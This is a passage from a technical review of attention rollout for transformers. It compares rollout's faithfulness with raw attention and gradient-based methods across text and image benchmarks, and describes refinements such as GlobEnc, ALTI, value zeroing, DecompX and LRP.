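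Similar software exists but is not yet ready for general use. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) computes summaries of the attention weights inside a fused kernel to detect when language models make false statements. Its code doesn't support sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to nearby ones, and its Python wrapper adds 47 to 60 milliseconds to every forward pass. That is longer than any rollout time in the table, though a compiled version could remove most of the delay.

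Even without a fused kernel, the model's code has to expose the attention matrices. PyHealth's rollout accepts only models with functions for reading them out. It also fails if the user has turned off gradient tracking, a common way to save memory, because the code that reads the attention also sets up a hook for gradients, even though rollout doesn't use them.

### Transformers on which rollout is undefined

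Seven of the eight models in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues are transformers, but rollout could run on only one of them, ViT-B/16. The other six have no class (CLS) token that attends to the whole image, so there is no CLS row to read.

The missing class token alone might be easy to work around. If a classifier averages the final vectors of all tokens, the average of all rows of $R$ could replace the CLS row. The harder problem is that these models also mix information in ways that don't fit the original formula:

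| Model | How it mixes information | Problem for rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | attention within local windows, which shift between layers | the number of tokens changes, so the matrices differ in size |
| PVT-v2 | attention to a reduced set of keys and values | a matrix with fewer columns than rows has no matching identity matrix |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | the number of tokens changes |
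| MobileViT-v2 | convolutions combined with attention | convolutions mix neighboring positions without attention weights |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | linear attention, which doesn't use softmax | the model computes no softmax weights |

Some of these problems have plausible solutions. For Swin, one could write the attention within windows as a large matrix, with zeros for pairs of tokens in different windows, and include another matrix wherever the model merges tokens. But the result would depend on choices that the original method doesn't settle, such as how to divide a merged token's score among its parts.

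AttnLRP has the same limitation because its published rules cover only standard softmax attention. The other 11 methods in the benchmark ran on all eight models, including a convolutional network with no attention.

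## How closely do rollout's scores match what the model depends on?

Rollout matched measured dependence well in the small sentence model on which Abnar and Zuidema first tried it. On larger text models the match is much weaker, and raw attention often does better. On photographs, rollout usually beats raw attention and random rankings but does worse than the best gradient-based methods.

### The 2020 correlations

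The sentence model, which predicts singular or plural verbs, has six layers of eight heads. For 2,000 test sentences, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores in the CLS row with the blank-out scores, and also with the gradients of the output with respect to each word. These are the average Spearman correlations:

| Scores | With blank-out | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
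| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow through all six layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the blank-out test, rollout does far better than the last layer's raw attention, but the first layer's raw attention does almost as well as rollout without multiplying weights across layers. The difference of 0.02 is small next to the standard deviation of about 0.25 between sentences. The result therefore supports using rollout over the last layer's raw attention, but gives little reason to prefer it to the first layer's.

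The first layer also shows that the correlations partly depend on how they treat CLS. Rollout through only one layer has a correlation of 0.32 with blank-out, compared with 0.69 for raw attention in the same layer. The two should rank the words identically, because adding the identity matrix halves every word's score and gives the other half to CLS. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the correlation includes CLS among the ranked tokens. The share that CLS keeps through the residual connections alone falls from 1/2 after one layer to 1/64 after six. Some of the rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from CLS moving down the ranking rather than from better tracing of the words.

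In two of the paper's examples, rollout gives a high score to a word that the model's prediction depends on. In the first, the sentence begins "the article on", and the model correctly predicts a singular verb. Changing "article" to "articles" flips the prediction. Rollout gives "article" a high score, but it also gives one to the distractor "systems". In the second, the model gets the verb wrong, and rollout gives a high score to a plural noun that isn't the verb's subject. Replacing that noun with a singular one flips the prediction, so the noun was a cause of the mistake.

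Abnar and Zuidema also tested the scores on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, after training it to classify sentences as positive or negative. They compared the scores only with gradients, on 100 sentences. Rollout's average correlation with the gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.54 in the sentence model. Raw attention averaged 0.09 in the last layer and 0.12 in the first. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02, and the differences between the three DistilBERT averages are too small to rank the methods. If rollout's correlations are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of them are negative.

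Very little of the first result carried over to the second model, possibly because the tasks differ. A single noun usually decides whether a verb is singular or plural, while the sentiment of a sentence can depend on several words together. The use of gradients for comparison may also be a reason, since they aren't ground truth either, and the paper gives no blank-out scores for DistilBERT.

The 2020 experiments are also limited because they compare rollout and attention flow only with raw attention, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out. A rise from 0.29 to 0.71 shows that rollout improves on a weak starting point, but not how it ranks among other attribution methods.

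Some uses of rollout don't require its scores to match what the output depends on. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it to study how attention spreads across tokens as layers combine, and explicitly doesn't interpret it as an explanation of predictions. A low correlation with blank-out doesn't undermine that use, but it does count against reading a rollout heat map as the reasons for an output.

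### Removing words from text

Qiang, Pan and colleagues ran a broader test on text in *AttCAT* (2022), applying eight methods to BERT on six datasets. Four contain reviews to classify as positive or negative (SST2, Amazon, Yelp and IMDB). QQP contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences where the first may imply or contradict the second.

For each text, they deleted the highest-scored 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability (larger is better). In a second version, they replaced the words with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, and averaged the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one (lower is better).

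| Dataset | Deletion: raw attention | Deletion: rollout | Deletion: AttCAT | Padding: raw attention | Padding: rollout | Padding: AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.371 | −0.885 | −0.641 | −1.319 |
| QQP | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.262 | 0.073 |
| MNLI | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.235 | 0.321 | 0.008 |
| Amazon | 0.384 | 0.324 | 0.457 | −1.729 | −1.303 | −2.332 |
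| Yelp | 0.394 | 0.277 | 0.473 | −2.017 | −1.055 | −3.169 |
| IMDB | 0.298 | 0.331 | 0.528 | −1.245 | −1.323 | −3.671 |

Rollout does worse than raw attention in nine of the 12 comparisons. The difference is largest on Yelp, where deleting rollout's top words lowers the probability by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 39 for raw attention's top words. Rollout does better in both comparisons on IMDB and in the deletion test on MNLI. AttCAT, which combines attention weights with the token vectors and their gradients, does better than rollout in 11 comparisons and ties in one. Rollout has the worst padding score of the eight methods on four of the six datasets.

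The padding scores for QQP and MNLI are hard to interpret. They are positive for all eight methods, which by the paper's formula means that the predicted class became more probable when padding replaced the words rated important. Deleting the words instead made it less probable on the same datasets. The results on reviews are easier to interpret because both padding and deletion lowered the probability, as expected.

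Qiang and colleagues also tested the methods on SQuADv2, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They counted how many tokens of the correct answer were among each method's 20 highest-scored tokens. The maximum possible average was 3.84. Rollout did poorly, averaging between 0.36 and 0.48 across three BERT-family models, while raw attention averaged between 1.27 and 1.65. Picking 20 tokens at random from a 150-token input would capture about 0.5. The test checks whether high scores fall on the correct answer, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly.

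The deletion results include no random ranking, so they don't show whether rollout's top words matter more than words picked by chance. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does include one, but it tests rollout only on VisualBERT and LXMERT, models that answer questions about pictures and take both words and image regions as tokens.

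Liu and colleagues' violation test replaces the token with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence changes in the direction the score implies. Rollout's scores are never negative, so its top token should support the answer, and a rise in confidence without that token counts as a violation. They also used four existing measures and averaged all results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

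| Measure | Random | Raw attention | Rollout | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while masking top-scored tokens (lower is better) | 0.581 | 0.477 | 0.533 | 0.451 |
| Confidence lost when keeping only top-scored tokens (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Confidence lost when removing top-scored tokens (higher is better) | 0.028 | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.318 |
| Rank correlation with the effect of removal (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.105 | 0.434 |
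| Share of violations (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.212 |

Generic Attention Attribution, which weights each layer's attention by its gradients, is the best method in every row. Rollout beats random scores on four of the five measures, but only by 13% to 37% of the best method's margin over random. On the second measure, keeping only the tokens that rollout scores highest preserves the model's confidence no better than keeping tokens chosen at random.

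Raw attention does better than rollout on every measure except violations, where both are close to chance. Removing the token that rollout scores highest increases the model's confidence in its answer in 43% of cases.

LXMERT may put rollout at a disadvantage. LXMERT has attention between words and image regions, but the original rollout formula covers only attention within one list of tokens, so applying it requires an adaptation that Abnar and Zuidema didn't specify. The results are also averages over both models, which hides any difference between them.

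All the models in these text tests are encoders. They give no direct evidence about decoders, the type of transformer behind most chatbots.

### Removing patches from images

Rollout does better on photographs. Chefer and colleagues compared six methods on the Vision Transformer, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They did this once starting with the highest-scored pixels, as the deletion score does, and once starting with the lowest-scored pixels, where accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

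| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. Partial LRP stops at the last attention layer. The new method multiplies LRP-style relevance scores by the gradients of the attention weights, then combines the layers as rollout does.

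The experiment doesn't include a random ranking, but the gap in the last column can still be used to compare rollout with chance. The top and bottom of a random ranking don't differ on average, so the two runs would give the same average curve and the average gap would be zero. In the invented dog example, the gap is 0.38 for map A and −0.38 for map B.

By this standard, rollout is far above chance. Its gap is 53% larger than raw attention's and 89% as large as that of the new method, which did best. Most of the shortfall is in the run that removes the highest-scored pixels, so rollout is somewhat worse than the new method at identifying the pixels the model depends on. It is almost as good at identifying those the model can do without.

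Rollout does better than raw attention on the image test, the reverse of most results on text. However, the image test uses a weaker form of raw attention, taken only from the last layer, which was also the weak layer in the 2020 sentence model. A comparison with first-layer attention would show whether multiplying attention across layers helps as much as these results suggest.

A gap above zero could also arise because rollout tends to highlight the center of any image. Photographers tend to put the main object there, so a fixed map that always highlights the center would probably beat a random ranking too. The experiment doesn't include such a map, so it can't separate this general tendency from information in rollout's scores that is specific to a particular photograph.

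A classifier's output may also change because an image with missing patches looks unfamiliar, rather than because useful information is gone. Ordinary classifiers are rarely trained on such images. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* addresses this by training the classifier further on images with random patches missing. Its experiments remove a patch by blocking all attention to it, so no black square or other fill value takes its place.

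The paper trains a second transformer to estimate each patch's Shapley value, a weighted average of how much adding that patch to different subsets of the others changes the classifier's output. It compares these estimates with rollout and other methods on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, photographs of pet breeds, and bone X-rays. The Shapley estimates performed best overall on several measures, including insertion and deletion scores.

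This is good evidence that scores can match measured dependence more closely than those of existing methods do. The result is less surprising given that the second transformer learns to predict the effects of removing patches, which most of the tests measure, while rollout does not use the model's output.

Su and Luo (2026) ran the most recent patch-removal test in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. They propose BiCAM, which weights attention and value vectors by gradients and keeps negative scores, so its maps can also show evidence against a class. They compared it with rollout, an LRP-based method and AGCAM, which also weights attention by gradients. The test sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time, again in both orders, and uses the gap between the two areas as the faithfulness score.

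| Images | Rollout | LRP-based | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.180 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

On ImageNet, rollout reaches 70% of BiCAM's score. It reaches 79% of the score of the LRP-based method, which seems to be the one by Chefer and colleagues. In their own experiment, the figure was 89%. The two experiments remove different amounts of the image and remove it in different ways, so the percentages needn't agree. In both, rollout scores clearly above chance and below a method that uses gradients.

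VOC and COCO are collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and here rollout falls much further behind. On VOC its score is only about a third of BiCAM's. The two orders of removal show where the loss occurs:

| VOC, two classes | Rollout | LRP-based | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest first (higher is better) | 0.862 | 0.923 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
| Highest first (lower is better) | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.501 | 0.469 |

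Removing the patches that rollout scores lowest does only slightly more damage than removing those that the other methods score lowest. But the model also performs well without rollout's highest-scored patches, which are supposed to be the ones it depends on. Rollout produces the same map whichever object the user asks about, so in a picture with two objects, a high score may belong to the other one.

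Su and Luo averaged the scores over five random seeds and found BiCAM's advantage statistically significant on all three datasets. The size of its lead deserves some caution because they both designed BiCAM and chose the test, just as the inventors of the other new methods in this section chose the tests for their own. Rollout's much lower scores on pictures with two objects are less likely to depend on the choice of test, because all three competing methods show the same contrast.

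### The 2026 benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues didn't propose a method of their own. Their benchmark, dated August 2026, tests its 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs. The photographs come from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. Each method explains the class that the model predicts, and the benchmark rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Since rollout runs only on ViT-B/16, the results for that model are the only ones that allow a comparison:

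| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Pointing game | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.089 | 0.73 | 0.023 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.76 | 0.476 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.660 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.016 | 0.64 | 0.650 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.015 | 0.49 | 0.593 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.93 | 0.706 |
| AttnLRP | −0.025 | 0.83 | 0.692 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.034 | 0.85 | 0.406 |
| VarGrad | −0.039 | 0.76 | 0.783 |
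| Saliency | −0.050 | 0.65 | 0.640 |
| LIME | −0.051 | 0.87 | 0.870 |
| Input × gradient | −0.083 | 0.64 | 0.677 |
| Rollout | −0.120 | 0.64 | 0.126 |

Most of the unfamiliar methods are gradient-based. GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ changes how Grad-CAM weights internal features. LIME instead masks different regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

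The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in the output as the image is occluded in steps of 448 features. Rollout's correlation is negative and the lowest of the 13 methods, which means that regions with higher scores tended to affect the output less. By this measure, rollout does worse than random scores, whose expected correlation is zero.

That seems to contradict the patch-removal results for ImageNet, where rollout was well above chance on the same architecture. The small step size may partly explain the difference. A patch covers 256 pixels, so 448 features are less than two patches, or under 1% of the image. Removing so little rarely changes a classifier's output much, so the test correlates small changes with scores that, for rollout, are nearly equal. The patch-removal tests eventually remove most of the image, so their results depend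 more on the broad ordering of regions.

The estimate may not measure the same thing on every model. For Grad-CAM, it changes from 0.229 on a convolutional network to −0.093 on MaxViT-S, one of the transformers. This is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. The average over 1,000 images is uncertain by less than 0.01 if the estimate varies between images about as much as the benchmark's faithfulness correlation, a related measure that does not distinguish between the methods.

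Nishankar and colleagues call the estimate inconclusive. Their test of whether the methods differ gives a p-value of 0.011, but correcting for testing five measures raises it to 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They attribute missing the threshold to having only eight models. The test excludes rollout because it requires results from every model, so rollout's last place was not tested for significance. That ranking counts against rollout, but it is weaker evidence than the results on two-object photographs, where rollout lost to every competitor by a wide margin on two datasets.

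Sparseness measures how concentrated a map's scores are. It is 0 when all scores are equal and near 1 when a few regions have almost all of the total. Rollout's sparseness of 0.126 is very low, since scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a sparseness of about 0.33. Nishankar and colleagues describe the maps as nearly flat, with much of the total on the background.

A flat map can still be faithful. RISE has the flattest maps in the table and the highest faithfulness estimate. The patch-removal tests use only the order of the regions. Small differences between scores can be enough to put the regions in a useful order, though they also make a heat map hard to read.

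### Finding the object

Rollout scores 0.64 in the benchmark's pointing game, which is probably slightly better than chance, but the advantage has little practical value. The boxes around the objects cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point has a 59% chance of success, and random points scored 0.61 in the benchmark's own trial. With 1,000 photographs, the uncertainty in rollout's score is about 0.015.

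Saliency, integrated gradients and input × gradient do no better, scoring 0.64 or 0.65, while Grad-CAM scores 0.93. However, the pointing game uses only one point of each map. The benchmark also has a stricter measure, the share of a map's total score that lies within the object's outline, but applies it only to gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family.

Other tests compare the whole map with the object. They keep the regions above a threshold and calculate the overlap, which is the area that the map and the object share divided by the area that either covers. Chefer and colleagues ran this test on 4,276 images with outlined objects. Rollout's average overlap was 55%, compared with 46% for raw attention, 41% for Grad-CAM and 62% for their own method.

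These rankings aren't very consistent across studies. Rollout scores 14 points higher than Grad-CAM here but 29 points lower in the pointing game. The studies use different measures, and they also differ in how they adapt Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks. Chefer and colleagues take its features from the last attention layer, while Nishankar and colleagues use the values that enter the last layer's first rescaling step.

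The threshold can also change which method scores higher. On ImageNet, Su and Luo found an overlap of 36% for rollout and 20% for the LRP-based method, although the LRP-based method had scored higher in the earlier experiment. They kept regions that scored at least half the maximum after rescaling, whereas Chefer and colleagues kept everything above the map's average. Su and Luo's stricter threshold leaves the LRP-based method marking only 22% of the target area, though 91% of what it marks is correct. Rollout marks 47% of the target area, and 73% of what it marks is correct.

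On VOC, rollout's overlap drops to 7%, compared with 17% for the LRP-based method, 36% for AGCAM and 37% for BiCAM's positive scores. Only 26% of the area rollout marks belongs to the target object, and the marked area covers 12% of that object. On COCO, rollout slightly beats the LRP-based method, 13% to 12%, but AGCAM and BiCAM again score more than twice as high. Overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, but here the results agree with those of the patch-removal test on the same collections.

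## What does rollout leave out, and what changes when that is put back?

Rollout uses only the model's attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* notes that this omits the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward layers. Rollout also averages the heads, assumes that the residual connection always contributes one half, and cannot show evidence against a class.

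Most methods that put these parts back keep the multiplication across layers and change the numbers in the matrices. DecompX and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead trace vectors, or shares of the output, through the whole network without multiplying matrices across layers.

### Value vectors

An attention weight sets the fraction of a value vector that a token passes on, but the vector itself may be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write one head's result for token $i$ as

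$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the matrix that combines the heads. Rollout uses $\alpha_{ij}$ and ignores $f(x_j)$.

Suppose b's value vectors are zero in both layers of the three-token example. CLS still gives b a weight of 0.6 in the last layer, but 0.6 times a zero vector is zero. No path carries b's content to CLS, yet rollout gives b a score of 0.335, higher than a's 0.285.

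Kobayashi and colleagues fix this by replacing the weight with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. We can then rescale each row of lengths to add up to 1, average the resulting matrix with the identity matrix and multiply the layers as before. If the value vectors of CLS and a are equally long, the scores become 0.48 for CLS, 0.52 for a and 0 for b.

Something close to this happens in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues examined 992 Wikipedia passages, each with a separator token after every paragraph. The separators received very large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short when their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

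A head's weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token in the text is useful. A token that collects weight for this reason is called an attention sink. The separator's short vectors support the idea that BERT's heads put weight on it to add almost nothing. Rollout still counts that weight as a contribution and carries it through every later multiplication.

In BERT, rarer words also had longer vectors. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore seems to play down common words like "the" through vector length, which rollout ignores.

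Image models have a related problem. Some large Vision Transformers store information about the whole picture in a few patch tokens, often in plain background, whose vectors are unusually long. Rollout would assign that information to the background patch because it treats each position as if it still represented its original patch. Using vector lengths wouldn't correct this, since these vectors are long and do contribute.

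A token that passes on no content can also affect the output. If we remove b from the example and the other match scores stay the same, the last-layer weights of CLS on itself and on a both rise from 0.2 to 0.5. This may change the output considerably, even though b contributed nothing to it directly. An exact account of the content that reaches CLS can therefore differ from a measurement of how much the output depends on each token.

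The measured gain from including vector lengths depends on where they are used. Liu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by vector lengths in the last layer of their two vision-and-language transformers. Compared with raw attention, the share of violations fell slightly, from 45% to 42%, and removing top-scored tokens reduced confidence by 0.146 instead of 0.136. But the rank correlation with the effect of removal dropped from 0.360 to 0.136.

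The gain is much larger within rollout. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, multiplied different kinds of matrices across the layers of BERT and compared the resulting CLS row with gradient scores. On the SST2 reviews, the average Spearman correlation was −0.24 for rollout. Replacing the attention weights with vector lengths, with everything else unchanged, raised it to 0.48. Each gradient score is the length of a word's input vector after multiplying it by its gradient, so this result shows agreement with another attribution method rather than with the effect of removing words.

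### The fixed share of the residual connection

Giving the residual connection the wrong share can change the ranking, because the share determines how much each layer's attention counts. In the three-token example, CLS attends mostly to a in the first layer and mostly to b in the second. If CLS actually keeps 80% of its vector in the second layer and takes only 20% from attention, its row in $M_2$ becomes (0.84, 0.04, 0.12). The final scores are then 0.51 for CLS, 0.29 for a and 0.19 for b, so a now ranks above b.

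To measure the share, GlobEnc first splits each token's new vector into the parts that come from each token of the layer's input:

$$z_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}f^h(x_j)+\mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i$$

The sum runs over the heads $h$, and the last term adds the residual connection to the part that token $i$ receives from itself. After adjusting the parts for normalization, which gives $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j}$, GlobEnc compares what came from other tokens with what came from the token itself:

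$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert}{\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert+\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

If the other tokens' parts add up to a vector of length 2 and the token's own part has length 8, the mixing ratio $r_i$ is 0.2. Rollout fixes it at about 0.5. Modarressi and colleagues report that an earlier study, which measured the ratio after the attention step and its normalization, found considerably lower values. By that measure, BERT's tokens keep more of their own vectors than rollout's ratio implies.

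Modarressi and colleagues tested using vector lengths and using measured residual shares, separately and together. The table gives each version's correlation with gradient scores. HateXplain is a dataset of posts to check for hate speech.

| Numbers in the matrices | Residual share | SST2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (rollout) | fixed | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights | measured | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
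| Vector lengths | fixed | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths | measured | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Either change improves all three results, and making both improves them more. Adding vector lengths helps more on SST2 and MNLI, while using the measured share helps slightly more on HateXplain. The comparison slightly favors the measured share, because the values in the second row come from GlobEnc's full analysis and already use information about the value vectors.

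These repairs keep most of rollout's speed advantage. On 256 short texts, computing the maps for every method in the GlobEnc comparison took five seconds, while a gradient method that measures the mixing between every pair of tokens in each layer took about two hours.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduce ALTI, which uses distances rather than lengths. It compares each input token's part of the attention block's output vector with the whole vector, and gives a larger share to parts that are closer to the whole. The part from the token at the output's own position includes the residual connection, so the same calculation determines its share.

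Measuring each part's distance from the sum can help when parts cancel out. Suppose a token's new vector is the sum of (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), which is (1, 1). Judged by length, the first part is the most important and the last is the least. ALTI uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, and the distances from (1, 1) are 4, 5 and 1. The last part is closest, so it counts as the most important, which makes sense because the other two largely cancel out.

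Like GlobEnc, ALTI multiplies its matrices across layers. Ferrando and colleagues report that its explanations are more faithful than those of gradient methods.

### Normalization and feed-forward layers

Normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The last step can lengthen some parts of a vector far more than others. GlobEnc applies the same operation to each part separately:

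$$g(z_{i\leftarrow j})=\frac{z_{i\leftarrow j}-m(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s(z_i)}\odot\gamma$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the part's entries, $s(z_i)$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector's entries, and $\gamma$ holds the learned factors. Since every part is divided by the same $s(z_i)$, the normalized parts still add up to the normalized vector, apart from a learned constant that GlobEnc ignores.

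Each BERT layer normalizes twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network. On SST2, including only the first normalization lowered the correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, while including both raised it to 0.77. The second normalization probably reverses much of the first one's effect on vector lengths. These results may not apply to the Vision Transformer, which normalizes the input to each step but not the residual connection.

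GlobEnc omits the feed-forward network itself. The network's activation function is nonlinear, so applying it to each part of a vector and adding the results doesn't give the same answer as applying it to the whole vector.

Value zeroing, the method proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), gets around this by running the layer again. To find out how much token $i$ depends on token $j$ in a given layer, it sets $j$'s value vectors to zero in all heads, recomputes the layer's output for $i$, and measures how much the direction of the vector changes:

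$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde{x}_i\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the original output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ the output without $j$'s value vectors. This includes the effect of normalization and the feed-forward network without having to split either into parts. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. Removing the token altogether would change the weights, and the measurement would then describe a different pattern of mixing.

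Value zeroing rescales each row of $C$ to add up to 1 and multiplies the matrices across layers as rollout does. However, it is slower than rollout because each layer has to run once for every token. For 197 tokens, this takes about as much computation as 197 forward passes. With the same computation, a user could remove each token from the input and measure the effect directly. Value zeroing is more useful for seeing what happens in individual layers, which removing input tokens can't show.

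### Averaged heads and missing signs

Averaging the heads gives each head the same influence, whatever its value vectors contain. It also discards the connection between each head's attention weights and its value vectors. In this invented example, a model with one layer and two heads judges whether a review is positive. CLS attends only to the words "good" and "garbage". A word's effect in a head is what its value vector would add to the score for "positive" if its attention weight were 1.

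| Word | Weight, head 1 | Effect, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Effect, head 2 | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | +3 | 0.1 | 0 | +2.4 |
| garbage | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, so the model's answer is weakly "positive" despite the word "garbage". The average weights are 0.45 for "good" and 0.55 for "garbage". Rollout halves both, so "garbage" still has the larger weight and appears on the map as the strongest reason for the answer "positive". Yet if we set the value vectors for "garbage" to zero, the score rises from 0.6 to 2.4.

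This combines two errors. If every effect in the second head were zero, "garbage" would contribute nothing, but its average weight would still be 0.55. Using vector lengths corrects that error, because a head with zero vectors then adds nothing. It doesn't restore the missing sign, since a length can't be negative.

Liu and colleagues give a real example from restaurant and shop reviews, in which the model labels a text negative that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Raw attention, with or without vector lengths, gives both phrases positive scores, although "good service" counts against the negative label.

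To test how much signs help, they also multiplied attention weights by different parts of their gradients. The table shows the resulting shares of violations.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

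Missing signs explain only part of the problem, although Liu and colleagues conclude that identifying the direction of an effect is crucial. Using the sign reduces violations, but using only the size of the gradient, which leaves every score positive, reduces them at least as much. Attention weights also rank the wrong tokens highest. These results seem to come from models with a single attention mechanism. In the two transformers, multiplying the last layer's weights by their gradients still left a violation rate of 29%.

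Some tests don't measure whether a method gets the signs of its scores right. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a patch with strong evidence against the predicted class counts as if it supported that class. This removes the signs from AttnLRP's scores but doesn't change rollout's, which are never negative.

### Tracing vectors instead of multiplying matrices

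All the methods that multiply matrices across layers reduce each connection to one nonnegative number, so they can't represent content that reaches CLS along two paths and cancels out. If token a's content arrives as (1, 0) on one path and (−1, 0) on the other, the total is zero, but the matrix product adds two positive amounts.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors separate all the way through the model. They write the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token $k$:

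$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k}$$

At the start, the vector at position $i$ has only one part, from token $i$ itself. The attention step with its residual connection then updates each part separately:

$$z_{i\Leftarrow k}=x_{i\Leftarrow k}+\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}\,f^h(x_{j\Leftarrow k})$$

The parts still add up to the full vector if the constant terms in $f^h$ are handled suitably. This decomposition follows the same paths as rollout but adds vectors instead of numbers. It doesn't have to assume how much the residual connection contributes or average over heads.

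The feed-forward activation still requires an approximation. For a given input, one can replace the function with multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input, which gives the right total and can be applied to each part. After the last layer, the classifier's output matrix turns each token's part of the CLS vector into a contribution to a class score. These contributions can be negative and differ between classes. According to the DecompX paper, the method consistently outperforms earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard tests of faithfulness.

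LRP works in the opposite direction, from the class score back to the input, under the rule that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total. In a linear step, each input $i$ gets a share of output $j$'s relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ added to output $j$. (In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero.) If contributions of 12 and −2 produce an output of 10, and the output's relevance is also 10, then the inputs receive 12 and −2. LRP can therefore show evidence against a class.

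At an activation function, LRP passes the relevance back unchanged, which has the same effect as treating the function as multiplication by a fixed ratio. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers applied the LRP rules only within the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward networks. A method based on LRP therefore does not necessarily cover the whole model.

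Attention is harder because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input. The layer computes $O=AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the value vectors. Two versions of LRP handle this differently:

- CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the value vectors.
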